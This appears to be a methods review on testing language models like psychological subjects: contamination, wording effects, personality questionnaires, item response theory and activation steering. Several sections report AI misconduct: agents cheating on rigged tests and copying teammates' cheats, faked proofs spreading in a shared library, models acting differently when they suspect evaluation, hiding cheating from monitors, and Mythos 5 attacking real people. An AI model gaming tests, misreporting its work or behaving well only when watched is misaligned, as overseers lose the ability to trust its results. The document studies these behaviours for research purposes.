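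The dispute over false beliefs concerned models that are now several generations old. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, newer models were inferring other people's mental states with increasing reliability by 2024. Recent models also make statements about what other people know without being given a false-belief story. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This doesn't show how the model arrived at that statement. Ullman's stories are still a good lesson in experimental design, but they are no longer much use as a test because they have been public since 2023.

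### Test items in the training text

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a set of classic problems from the psychology of judgement. In one, the reader must judge whether Linda, a politically active woman, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second answer, although it can't be more likely than the first. GPT-3 made some of the same errors as people. But small changes to such problems could cause it to make serious errors, which suggests that some of its human-like answers depended on familiar wording.

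Hagendorff and colleagues report that these biases had largely disappeared from the newest models by 2024. The models may have become better at reasoning, or they may have been trained on the published solutions. Testing them on the original problems can't show which explanation is right. Either way, GPT-3's errors are not evidence about how models make decisions in 2026.

The usual remedy, recommended in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), is to write new items. Changing only the names and objects may not be enough, because a model can recognise the pattern of a familiar puzzle. With larger changes, however, the new item may no longer measure the same thing. Löhn and colleagues reviewed 25 studies from 2022 and 2023 and found that nine had altered their test items. Only one, a study of anxiety, gave evidence that the altered items were still valid. Scores on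 the original and reworded questions were correlated and did not differ significantly.

If two conditions use the same items, the model's familiarity with those items affects both, so some of its effect cancels out when the results are compared. A single score, such as "the model passes 90 percent of false-belief tests", includes the full effect of familiarity.

### Many wordings

Models are unusually sensitive to how a question is asked. Shah and colleagues describe how some models tend to answer yes. A model that answers yes 80 percent of the time, whatever the question, will score 80 percent on a test where yes is always correct, but 50 percent on a test where half the correct answers are no. The content of a question can matter as much as its form. In one set of experiments that Hagendorff and colleagues describe, models, like people, reasoned more accurately about believable situations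 than about abstract ones with the same logic.

An experimenter can test whether a model's answers are consistent by presenting each question in several wordings and reversing the order of the answer options. One study in the review by Löhn and colleagues applied this test to personality scales. The models either changed their answers when the order was reversed or chose the same option regardless of its meaning. Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model repeat its answer to the same wording, but a different wording may still produce a different answer.

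Löhn and colleagues derived seven requirements from professional standards for testing people. None of the 25 studies reviewed provided evidence of meeting all seven, even though the reviewers gave full marks on a requirement to any study that offered some evidence of meeting it.

| Requirement | What the 25 studies did |
|---|---|
| Stable scores across repetitions and wordings | Several varied the order of answer options, but only one found evidence of stability that way |
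| Evidence that the test measures the intended construct | Most gave none |
| A format that suits the model | All made some effort, but none showed that a task converted to text was still valid |
| Items absent from the training text | Most took no precautions |
| Validity for every model compared | One of the ten studies that compared models examined this thoroughly |
| Valid translations | Two studies used more than one language, and one of these used validated translations |
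| A procedure that others can repeat | Two studies fully met this requirement |

These are early studies, and 17 of them tested only GPT models, so the table is a better guide to what can go wrong than to the quality of research in 2026.

### How much fifty samples are worth

Because a model's answers are partly random, experimenters sample each prompt several times. It is easy to overestimate how much information this provides. Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts, samples each 50 times and gets 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If their correlation is ρ, then k prompts with m samples each are worth about

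km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Survey statisticians use this formula when they interview several people from the same household. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. It would arise, for example, if half the prompts got a yes about 85 percent of the time and the other half about 15 percent.

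| Prompts | Samples of each | Answers | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If half the answers are yes, a researcher who treats 1,000 answers as independent will report a margin of error of 3 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 16 points. Sampling more answers to the same 20 prompts hardly reduces the correct margin, but writing more prompts reduces it a lot, provided they really are different. A thousand paraphrases of the popcorn story would mostly measure how the model handles that story.

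The discount applies to claims about prompts of this kind in general, so someone who cares only about these 20 prompts can count all the samples. Comparing two conditions on the same prompts also helps, because differences between prompts cancel out when they affect both conditions equally. A claim about language models in general still requires testing several models.

### An experiment on contagious cheating

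In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) applied many of these principles to test whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent was one session of a model that could read files, write code and run tests. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

Every agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to treat the test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could stay honest by pointing out the fault, or by handing in a correct program and accepting that one test would fail. Agents cheated if they wrote code that passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input. A program flagged suspicious submissions,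 and language models that weren't shown the experimental condition checked them.

Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

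This difference is very large, but observing a live team can't establish its cause. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would lead to both more cheats in the record and more cheating among the agents who read it. In later experiments, Vaid planted a real cheater's code in the record and changed one feature at a time. Most conditions had 84 agents, with six runs on each of 14 problems. These are some of the results for the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

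| Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Show one accepted cheat instead of none | 44% | 96% |
| Add a line that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence explaining how acceptance works | 96% | 81% |
| Add an honest teammate's warning, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |

Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a predicted range for each hypothesis. This practice, called preregistration, prevents a researcher from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The statistical tests compared agents working on the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty could not distort the comparison between conditions.

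Across ten comparisons with 1,779 agents, the odds of cheating were 119 times as high after agents saw a teammate's cheat (95 percent confidence interval 72 to 197). The odds are the number of agents who cheated divided by the number who did not. If 4 percent cheat without seeing a teammate's cheat, this ratio implies that about 83 percent will cheat after seeing one. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to the choice of the 14 problems.

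The evidence that cheating emerges "spontaneously" is weaker. In the first round, 33 percent of team agents cheated, although the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid attributes this to a sentence telling them that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. These groups differ in whether the agents worked in teams as well as in whether they read the sentence, but the low rate of cheating among lone agents in the first experiment makes the sentence the likely cause.

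Agents may copy cheats because the "accepted" label works as permission, much as people break rules more readily when they see others get away with it. The effects of the label and the audit line support this explanation. But no correct program can pass the tests, so a cheat also shows agents how to pass, and they could copy it without any sense of what the group approves. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid's results support both explanations.

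Agents were also more likely to copy cheats written by other agents (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). A researcher who had used only handwritten examples would have found a much weaker effect.

Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Cheating reached 34 percent in networks with random links and 26 percent in clustered ones. This comparison has little statistical power because each network counts as one observation, so the experiment had only 12 observations despite including more than 9,000 agents.

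About 80 percent of the agents were gpt-5.6-luna. The main effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the models may rank differently in other settings, and notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

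An incident at Google DeepMind suggests that the effect can also occur without planted records, outside a designed experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that an agent working on mathematical proofs discovered it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Vaid's comparisons help to explain why this can happen.

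### Silent updates

A company can change the model behind a product name without telling its users. If a researcher tests the control condition in March and the treatment condition in April, a change in behaviour caused by an update between them can look like an effect of the treatment. Running the conditions in mixed order prevents this, and using a dated snapshot of the model is better. Vaid fixed the snapshot and settings of each OpenAI model in a configuration file.

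Only two of the studies that Löhn and colleagues reviewed fully met the requirement for a repeatable procedure, mainly because most used commercial models, with no guarantee that the same version would remain available. Other researchers can still repeat an experiment on a newer model, but if the result differs, they won't know whether the original finding was wrong or the model has changed. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

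### Models that suspect a test

Human subjects often guess what an experimenter hopes to find and act accordingly. Psychologists therefore invent cover stories and ask people afterwards what they suspected. A similar problem now arises with language models. According to 凤凰网, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96 percent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

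In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) distinguishes a model's awareness of a test from invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not it suspects a test. In Anthropic's audit, which used readings of the models' internal activity, a judge model labelled test awareness as having shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent from Opus 5.5. cheema objects that these figures don't measure how much the choices changed or whether they improved.

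*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests whether models behave differently when told that a task is part of a benchmark. The task tempted a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and some runs included a line describing it as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. Four days earlier, peralice had written about models that did not respond to such cues.

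peralice calls the result tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and one task. The extra line may also have acted as a hint to behave well. A third condition, in which the line describes a benchmark of speed, would help to separate the two effects. The 34 percent may itself be too low an estimate of how often the model would cheat in real use, because it may already have suspected a test in some of those runs.

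Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case in Vaid's experiments but cheated about 30 percent of the time on peralice's wider benchmark. Either study alone would give the wrong idea of how honest the model is in general.

Suspicion of being tested distorts a comparison if it differs between conditions. If every agent in Vaid's study suspected a test, the overall rate of cheating might be misleading, but the effect of the label could still be real. The results would be harder to interpret if a planted cheat made the situation look more or less artificial. A researcher can check for this by asking separate copies of the model in each condition how likely it is that the situation is a test.

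AISI found that models did not reliably report their own cheating when asked afterwards, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, points out that models can also be aware of a test without saying so, and argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internals.

When a model may suspect a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of good character, because a model that behaves well only when watched would act the same way as an honest one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of evaluation.

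During an AISI security test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

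### The same answers from different processes

Even a well-designed experiment may not show how the model produces its answers. A child who has memorised that 6 × 7 is 42 and a child who adds up six sevens will give the same answer. A question such as 68 × 47 might distinguish them, because few children have memorised it. Similarly, only strings such as ")(" could distinguish the counting rule from the nesting rule in Wang and Murfet's parentheses networks.

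Researchers can use behaviour to distinguish two processes if they have thought of both and can find an input on which the outputs differ. They can't rule out a process nobody has considered if it gives the same answers as the favoured one on every question asked. Some processes give the same answers on every possible question. For example, a system could multiply 6 by 7 by adding six sevens or seven sixes. The two methods give the same total for any two whole numbers, so the system's answers can't show which one it uses.

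Psychologists often use response times to distinguish such processes, since a longer calculation usually takes longer. A standard transformer passes every token through the same layers, so the time per token is a poor measure of difficulty. Shah and colleagues discuss two substitutes. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal has helped predict how people process sentences, but surprisal from larger models doesn't necessarily predict human reading times better.

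The other substitute is the length of a model's written reasoning. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, or leave out what determined its choice, so the reasoning may not be an accurate record of the process, though it looks more like one than the first substitute does.

Shah and colleagues argue that a match between a model's behaviour and people's explains little unless researchers also compare different models or deliberately alter one. Their running example is a study that turned visual puzzles from an intelligence test into grids of digits. Language models solved these about as well as people did. But the conversion had replaced each shape with a list of its attributes, so the models didn't have to work out which features of a picture mattered. The result therefore leaves open whether the models reason as people do.

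A correct answer may not show the ability that the task was meant to measure. AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted to cheat, so a completed task may only mean that the model found a flaw in the test. Reading the submitted work will often reveal the cheating, but a researcher may have to change something inside the network to find out which of two processes produced an honest answer.

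## Personality questionnaires and ability tests

Psychologists also use tests that score each subject on a trait or ability, such as extraversion or skill at mathematics. Researchers have given many such tests to language models. A score is useful only if the answers it combines reflect the same trait or ability and if it helps predict behaviour outside the test.

### From answers to a construct

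A personality questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some items are reversed, so that agreeing indicates less of the trait. An extravert should disagree with "I am quiet around strangers", so the psychologist subtracts that rating from 6, which turns a 2 into a 4. The extraversion score is the average over all the extraversion items.

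Besides repeating or rewording a test, psychologists check its reliability by seeing whether its items agree with one another. The usual measure of this agreement is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between pairs, it is roughly

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give 3/3.7 ≈ 0.81, which is above the conventional minimum of 0.7. The formula does not depend on why the items are correlated.

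Researchers use factor analysis to explain the correlations between many items by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. An item's loading is its correlation with a factor. If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor and nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations. For personality questionnaires answered by people, this often yields the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). In a well-designed questionnaire, each item has a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others.

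Validity requires several kinds of evidence. Löhn and colleagues list expert judgement of the items, interviews about how people arrived at their answers, and factor analysis. Scores should also correlate strongly with other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and much less with tests of different traits (discriminant validity). Criterion validity means that scores relate to outcomes outside the test as theory predicts.

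Evidence that a questionnaire is valid for one group may not hold for another. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, point out that psychologists check whether a questionnaire works the same way in two human populations before comparing their scores. They argue that giving a questionnaire to language models requires at least as careful a check.

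### The best results for a questionnaire

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, to 18 models from Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI (*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, 2023). Factor analysis and alpha need respondents who differ, so the team combined 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answers. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The team put each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

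Models with further training to follow instructions did well, especially large ones. In Google's Flan-PaLM 540B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores on the long questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.90 with scores for the same trait on the short one. In base models, which had learned only to predict text, the average was close to zero. In the better models, the scores were also related to scores on other questionnaires much as they are in people. For example, higher agreeableness scores went with lower aggression scores.

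The team then tried to shape each trait at nine levels, using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Flan-PaLM 540B's median scores differed by an average of 3.67 points between the lowest and highest levels, out of a possible 4. Four models also wrote social media posts while assigned these personalities, and software estimated the writer's personality from the text. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

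This is strong evidence that a capable model can play a described character consistently across hundreds of separate prompts. But the description in the prompt influences both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two would correlate even if the model had no personality of its own. That may not matter to a company that needs to check whether its chatbot is as cheerful as intended.

Sühr and colleagues obtained worse results with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They used 100 described characters and a 60-item questionnaire designed to separate the Big Five cleanly, but the items did not fall into the five expected groups in any of the models. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is acceptable, a statistical model that divides each trait into three parts scored 0.90 for people and between 0.39 and 0.61 for the language models. Alpha, a measure of reliability, was still between 0.70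 and 0.94, so checking reliability alone would not have revealed the problem.

Both teams tested GPT-3.5, and their results are compatible. In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, GPT-3.5's scores on two tests of the same trait had an average correlation of 0.84. This was only 0.28 higher than the average for tests of different traits, which was therefore about 0.56 in size. In people, the Big Five are only weakly correlated. GPT-3.5's characters may have differed mainly along one broad dimension, perhaps from pleasant to unpleasant, in which case two questionnaires could agree well without measuring five separate traits. The larger models separated the traits better.

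### A model that answers 4 to everything

Suppose a model answers 4 to all ten items on a five-point extraversion scale. If five items are reverse-scored, those answers count as 6 − 4 = 2, and the model scores (5 × 4 + 5 × 2)/10 = 3, whatever its character. With two reversed items it scores 3.6, and with none it scores 4. The choice of items can therefore make the same model look average or extraverted. A balanced scale avoids making the model look extraverted, but a score of 3 still looks like an average personality.

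Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from the habit of agreeing. Let F be the average raw rating on forward items and R the average on reversed ones. On a five-point scale, the estimates are

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2  and  bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
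| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Extravert without bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Extravert who tends to agree | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

F and R will be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues compared 20,993 people with 56 models on the same 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues used. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Under their assumptions, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, where ρ is the correlation between F and R, which gives 9 percent for people and 84 percent for models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16 percent in people and from 81 to 90 percent in models.

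Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item. Leaving them out weakened the correlations but did not change their sign. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion weights, larger models were only slightly less biased. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half the average bias of the open ones, but more than twice that of the average person.

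The bias also explains why alpha can be misleadingly high. Across 29 scales and tasks, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average agreement between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. When nearly all items were scored in the same direction, the models' alpha was 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, agreement fell to about zero and alpha could be negative. Replacing questionnaires with choices doesn't remove the problem, because some of the tasks asked for a choice between two lotteries, where a habit of picking option B can look like a taste for risk.

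These percentages describe differences between models. If every developer trained its model to be equally agreeable, this shared trait would not contribute to those differences, and Meyer and colleagues would attribute the remaining variation to bias. They leave open whether models have dispositions that a better test could measure. They also doubt that training models to please users explains the bias, because some models tend to disagree.

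### Answers that look good

Reversed items do not remove every bias. Someone who wants to make a good impression will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm person would.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for this by varying how many of a questionnaire's 100 items appeared in each prompt. When the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, which would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on the five-point scale. When the number rose from one to ten, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 but only 0.18 for Llama 2.

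A likely cause of the shift is that the models recognise the test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five items at once. Reversing all the items reduced GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree may explain part of the shift but not all of it. These models date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones are probably at least as good at recognising a published questionnaire.

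### Self-reports and behaviour

Even an unbiased questionnaire is of little use for studying a model if its scores don't predict what the model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires about the Big Five and self-control to 12 instruction-trained models, ranging from a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models also did several tasks adapted from psychology. In one, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that good cards would earn points and bad ones would lose them. In another, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing the answer counted as sycophancy. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

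Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent were in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with 50 percent by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, at 82 percent.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable and checked whether the instruction could be detected from their scores. In a logistic regression, self-reported agreeableness had a coefficient of 3.95, so each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds that the model had received the instruction by about 52. Sycophancy had a coefficient of 0.03, which raises the odds by only 3 percent and could easily be due to chance. Other wordings of the instruction gave sycophancy coefficients of up to 0.32, still far below those for the questionnaire.

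The social media posts, by contrast, matched the questionnaire scores well. Writing a post in character is much closer to describing oneself than playing a card game is, so a questionnaire may predict a chatbot's tone better than its decisions. The tasks could also partly explain the weak links, since the lottery choices in Meyer and colleagues' study were at least as biased as the questionnaires. Han and colleagues did not include reasoning models. Still, a questionnaire alone is not good evidence that a model will be honest or careful.

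### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They asked standard open questions about the past, relationships and work, and gave the models clinical questionnaires. Although no prompt had mentioned trauma, the models often described their training as a painful childhood. Gemini compared its trainers to strict parents and called adversarial safety testing "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Claude repeatedly declined to play the client and said that it had no feelings to report.

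The scores depended heavily on how the test was given. The GAD-7 has seven questions about anxiety and is scored from 0 to 21, and a score of 10 or more counts as at least moderate anxiety in a person. One version of ChatGPT scored 12 when given the questions one at a time and 0 when given them all together. The team then varied the interviewer's manner, with 25 sessions for each style.

| Interviewer | Average GAD-7 | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
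|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist who reframes each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declines emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

The models identified the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognition alone can't explain the difference. One session with the last interviewer produced no score because the model declined to answer the items.

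The obvious explanation is role-play, because training text contains many therapy transcripts and trauma memoirs, and a model playing a therapy client can easily describe its training as a childhood. Khadangi and colleagues accept that models can readily draw on this material, but argue that the models also have a stable tendency to organise their self-descriptions around training, evaluation and constraint. They call this tendency an "alignment conflict schema" and do not claim that the models suffer.

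Their best evidence is against a third explanation, that the model builds a distressed character as the conversation goes on. They counted themes such as punishment, evaluation and replaceability in each answer. The first answer averaged 2.33 such themes whether or not the model would have access to its earlier answers later in the conversation. Starting a new chat for every question left the overall level almost unchanged. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist.

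None of this rules out role-play, because a fresh chat still included the same kind of question and often the same role. A performance review also prompts answers about evaluation and limits. When the team required unemotional, third-person answers, shame disappeared from all 175 of them, while 60 percent still mentioned training explicitly. Developers do train, test and restrict these models, so it is unsurprising that answers about their past mention this. That part of the account is stable and largely true, while the descriptions of suffering vary with the interviewer. The GAD-7 results are therefore poor evidence that a model is anxious, though a chatbot that tells a vulnerable user it feels ashamed and replaceable may do harm whatever the cause.

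### Who counts as a person

Psychologists found the Big Five by applying factor analysis to differences between people. A pattern found this way need not hold within any one person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but a typist who speeds up will make more. Anyone who applies factor analysis to language models has to decide what to compare in place of people.

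| "People" | Why their answers differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Different training | The 56 models of Meyer and colleagues |
| Characters | Different descriptions in the prompt | The 100 characters of Sühr and colleagues |
| Prompts | Different wordings of the same question | The 25 wordings that Serapio-García and colleagues used with each self-description |
| Samples | Random choice of tokens | Repeated answers from one model to one prompt |

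Whether a study treats simulated characters or different models as its respondents can reverse its conclusion. On the same 300 items, the answers of simulated characters were highly consistent in the better models, while the answers of 56 models in their default state mostly reflected bias. The studies used mostly different models, but their results would not conflict even if the models were the same, because one concerns how well a model can play different characters and the other concerns how models differ without an assigned character. Repeated samples from one model often vary too little to be useful. When Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperatures of up to 1 without assigning characters, most items got the same answer each time.

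Norms raise the same problem. A human score of "high" means high compared with other people. *MindShift* (2025) adapts the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, and scales its scores against a population of language models because the models' average scores differ so much from people's. A high score then means high compared with other models, so it may change when someone adds models to the comparison.

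The most useful way to check whether a particular model has a trait is to test several models, each with many ordinary prompts. If scores differ more between models than they do across prompts for each model, there is something stable to measure. Otherwise, the score mainly reflects the prompt.

### Ability and difficulty

Ability tests have right answers, but the percentage that a model gets right depends on how hard the questions were as well as on its ability. Item response theory separates the two. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

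P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The parameter a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones.

Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a question has b = 0 and a = 1.5. Then P = 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. On a harder question with b = 2 and the same a, the probability falls to 0.18, and when difficulty equals ability it is one half. If a were only 0.5, the probabilities for the two questions would be 0.62 and 0.38. A computer estimates θ, a and b together from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Multiple-choice tests often need an extra number for guessing, since a model that guesses at random will still get a quarter of four-option questions right on average.

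*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI. P becomes the model's score on a benchmark, θ the model's overall capability and b the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Such cases are common because developers stop using a benchmark once most new models score close to 100 percent.

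Suppose every benchmark has a = 1. An old model scores 27 percent on an old benchmark, which places it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 73 percent on the same benchmark, 1 unit above its difficulty, but only 12 percent on a new benchmark, 2 units below. The new benchmark is therefore 3 units harder than the old one. If the latest model scores 88 percent on the new benchmark, it is 2 units above that benchmark and 6 units above the old model, even though those two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

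The comparison depends on the model in the middle. If its developer had trained it on the old benchmark's questions, its score there would be too high, the new benchmark would look harder than it is, and the gap between the oldest and latest models would be too wide. Using many overlapping models and benchmarks reduces this risk. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, so a model that is excellent at coding and poor at law will get an intermediate score that describes neither ability.

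### One factor across models

That assumption works better than one might expect. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 12 tests taken by 591 language models and found that models good at one test tended to be good at the others. They extracted a general factor from the scores, much as psychologists do when they measure general intelligence in people. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that a single dimension accounted for about 80 percent of the variation between models on a set of common benchmarks. Some researchers prefer more factors, including Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), who described 29 models with three, for comprehension, reasoning and basic language modelling.

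A strong general factor can appear without a general ability. Suppose ten skills are related only because each improves with the amount of computing used in training, with a correlation of 0.9. Any two skills then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the first factor explains (1 + 9 × 0.81)/10, or about 83 percent, of the variation. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the correlations and the factor would vanish. Shared training data could have a similar effect. Many published models are also modified copies of a few base models, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 separately trained models would.

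Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general scores, though the gains shrank as models grew. They left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge. Psychologists have had a similar debate about human intelligence since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could arise if each test drew on a different mixture of many small, independent abilities.

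Developers can test whether the general factor reflects a shared ability by deliberately training models differently. The question is harder to settle in people because nobody can randomly assign children to very different upbringings. Developers could give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics, give another copy the same amount of ordinary text, and compare the two on law, chess and translation. If the factor reflects a shared ability that mathematics exercises, the first copy should also do better on these other tests. If the factor is due only to models getting more of everything at once, the gains should stay in mathematics. The factor would then still predict the scores of the next ordinary model fairly well, but not those of a model trained mainly for one skill.

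## Looking for emotions, character and self-knowledge in activations

Researchers who have access to a model's activations can look for a construct such as anger inside the network as well as in its answers. They search for a pattern of activations that accompanies anger, then strengthen or weaken that pattern and see whether the model behaves differently.

### A direction for a trait

The usual way to look for anger in a language model takes four steps.

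1. Run the model on many texts that show anger and many that don't, and record the residual stream at one layer.

2. Average the activations in each group and subtract the second mean from the first. The difference is a vector v, which the researcher treats as the direction of anger.

3. Test v on new texts. The score of an activation h is its component along v, which is h·v/|v|. High scores should go with angry texts.

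4. Add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing, or subtract one, and see whether its behaviour changes. This is called steering.

Suppose a model keeps only two numbers per token. Two angry texts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with a mean of (5, 2), and two calm ones give (1, 1) and (3, 3), with a mean of (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 0). The second number varies within both groups but has the same average in each, so it cancels. A new text with activations (4, 9) scores 4 along this direction, closer to the angry mean of 5 than to the calm mean of 2.

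Only properties that the two groups share cancel out, so if the angry texts were also shorter, the direction would partly encode length. Even a network with random weights can yield a direction that separates two groups of texts, so the last two steps matter more than the first two.

### Character traits

Runjin Chen and colleagues automated these steps in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They studied three traits, which they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up), in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. For each trait, another language model wrote 40 questions and five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be malicious or to be kind. The researchers used half of the questions to extract the direction and the other half to test it.

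The score at the last token of a prompt, before the model had written anything, correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Much of this correlation came from differences between prompts that plainly encouraged the trait and those that plainly discouraged it, and the scores predicted less among similar prompts.

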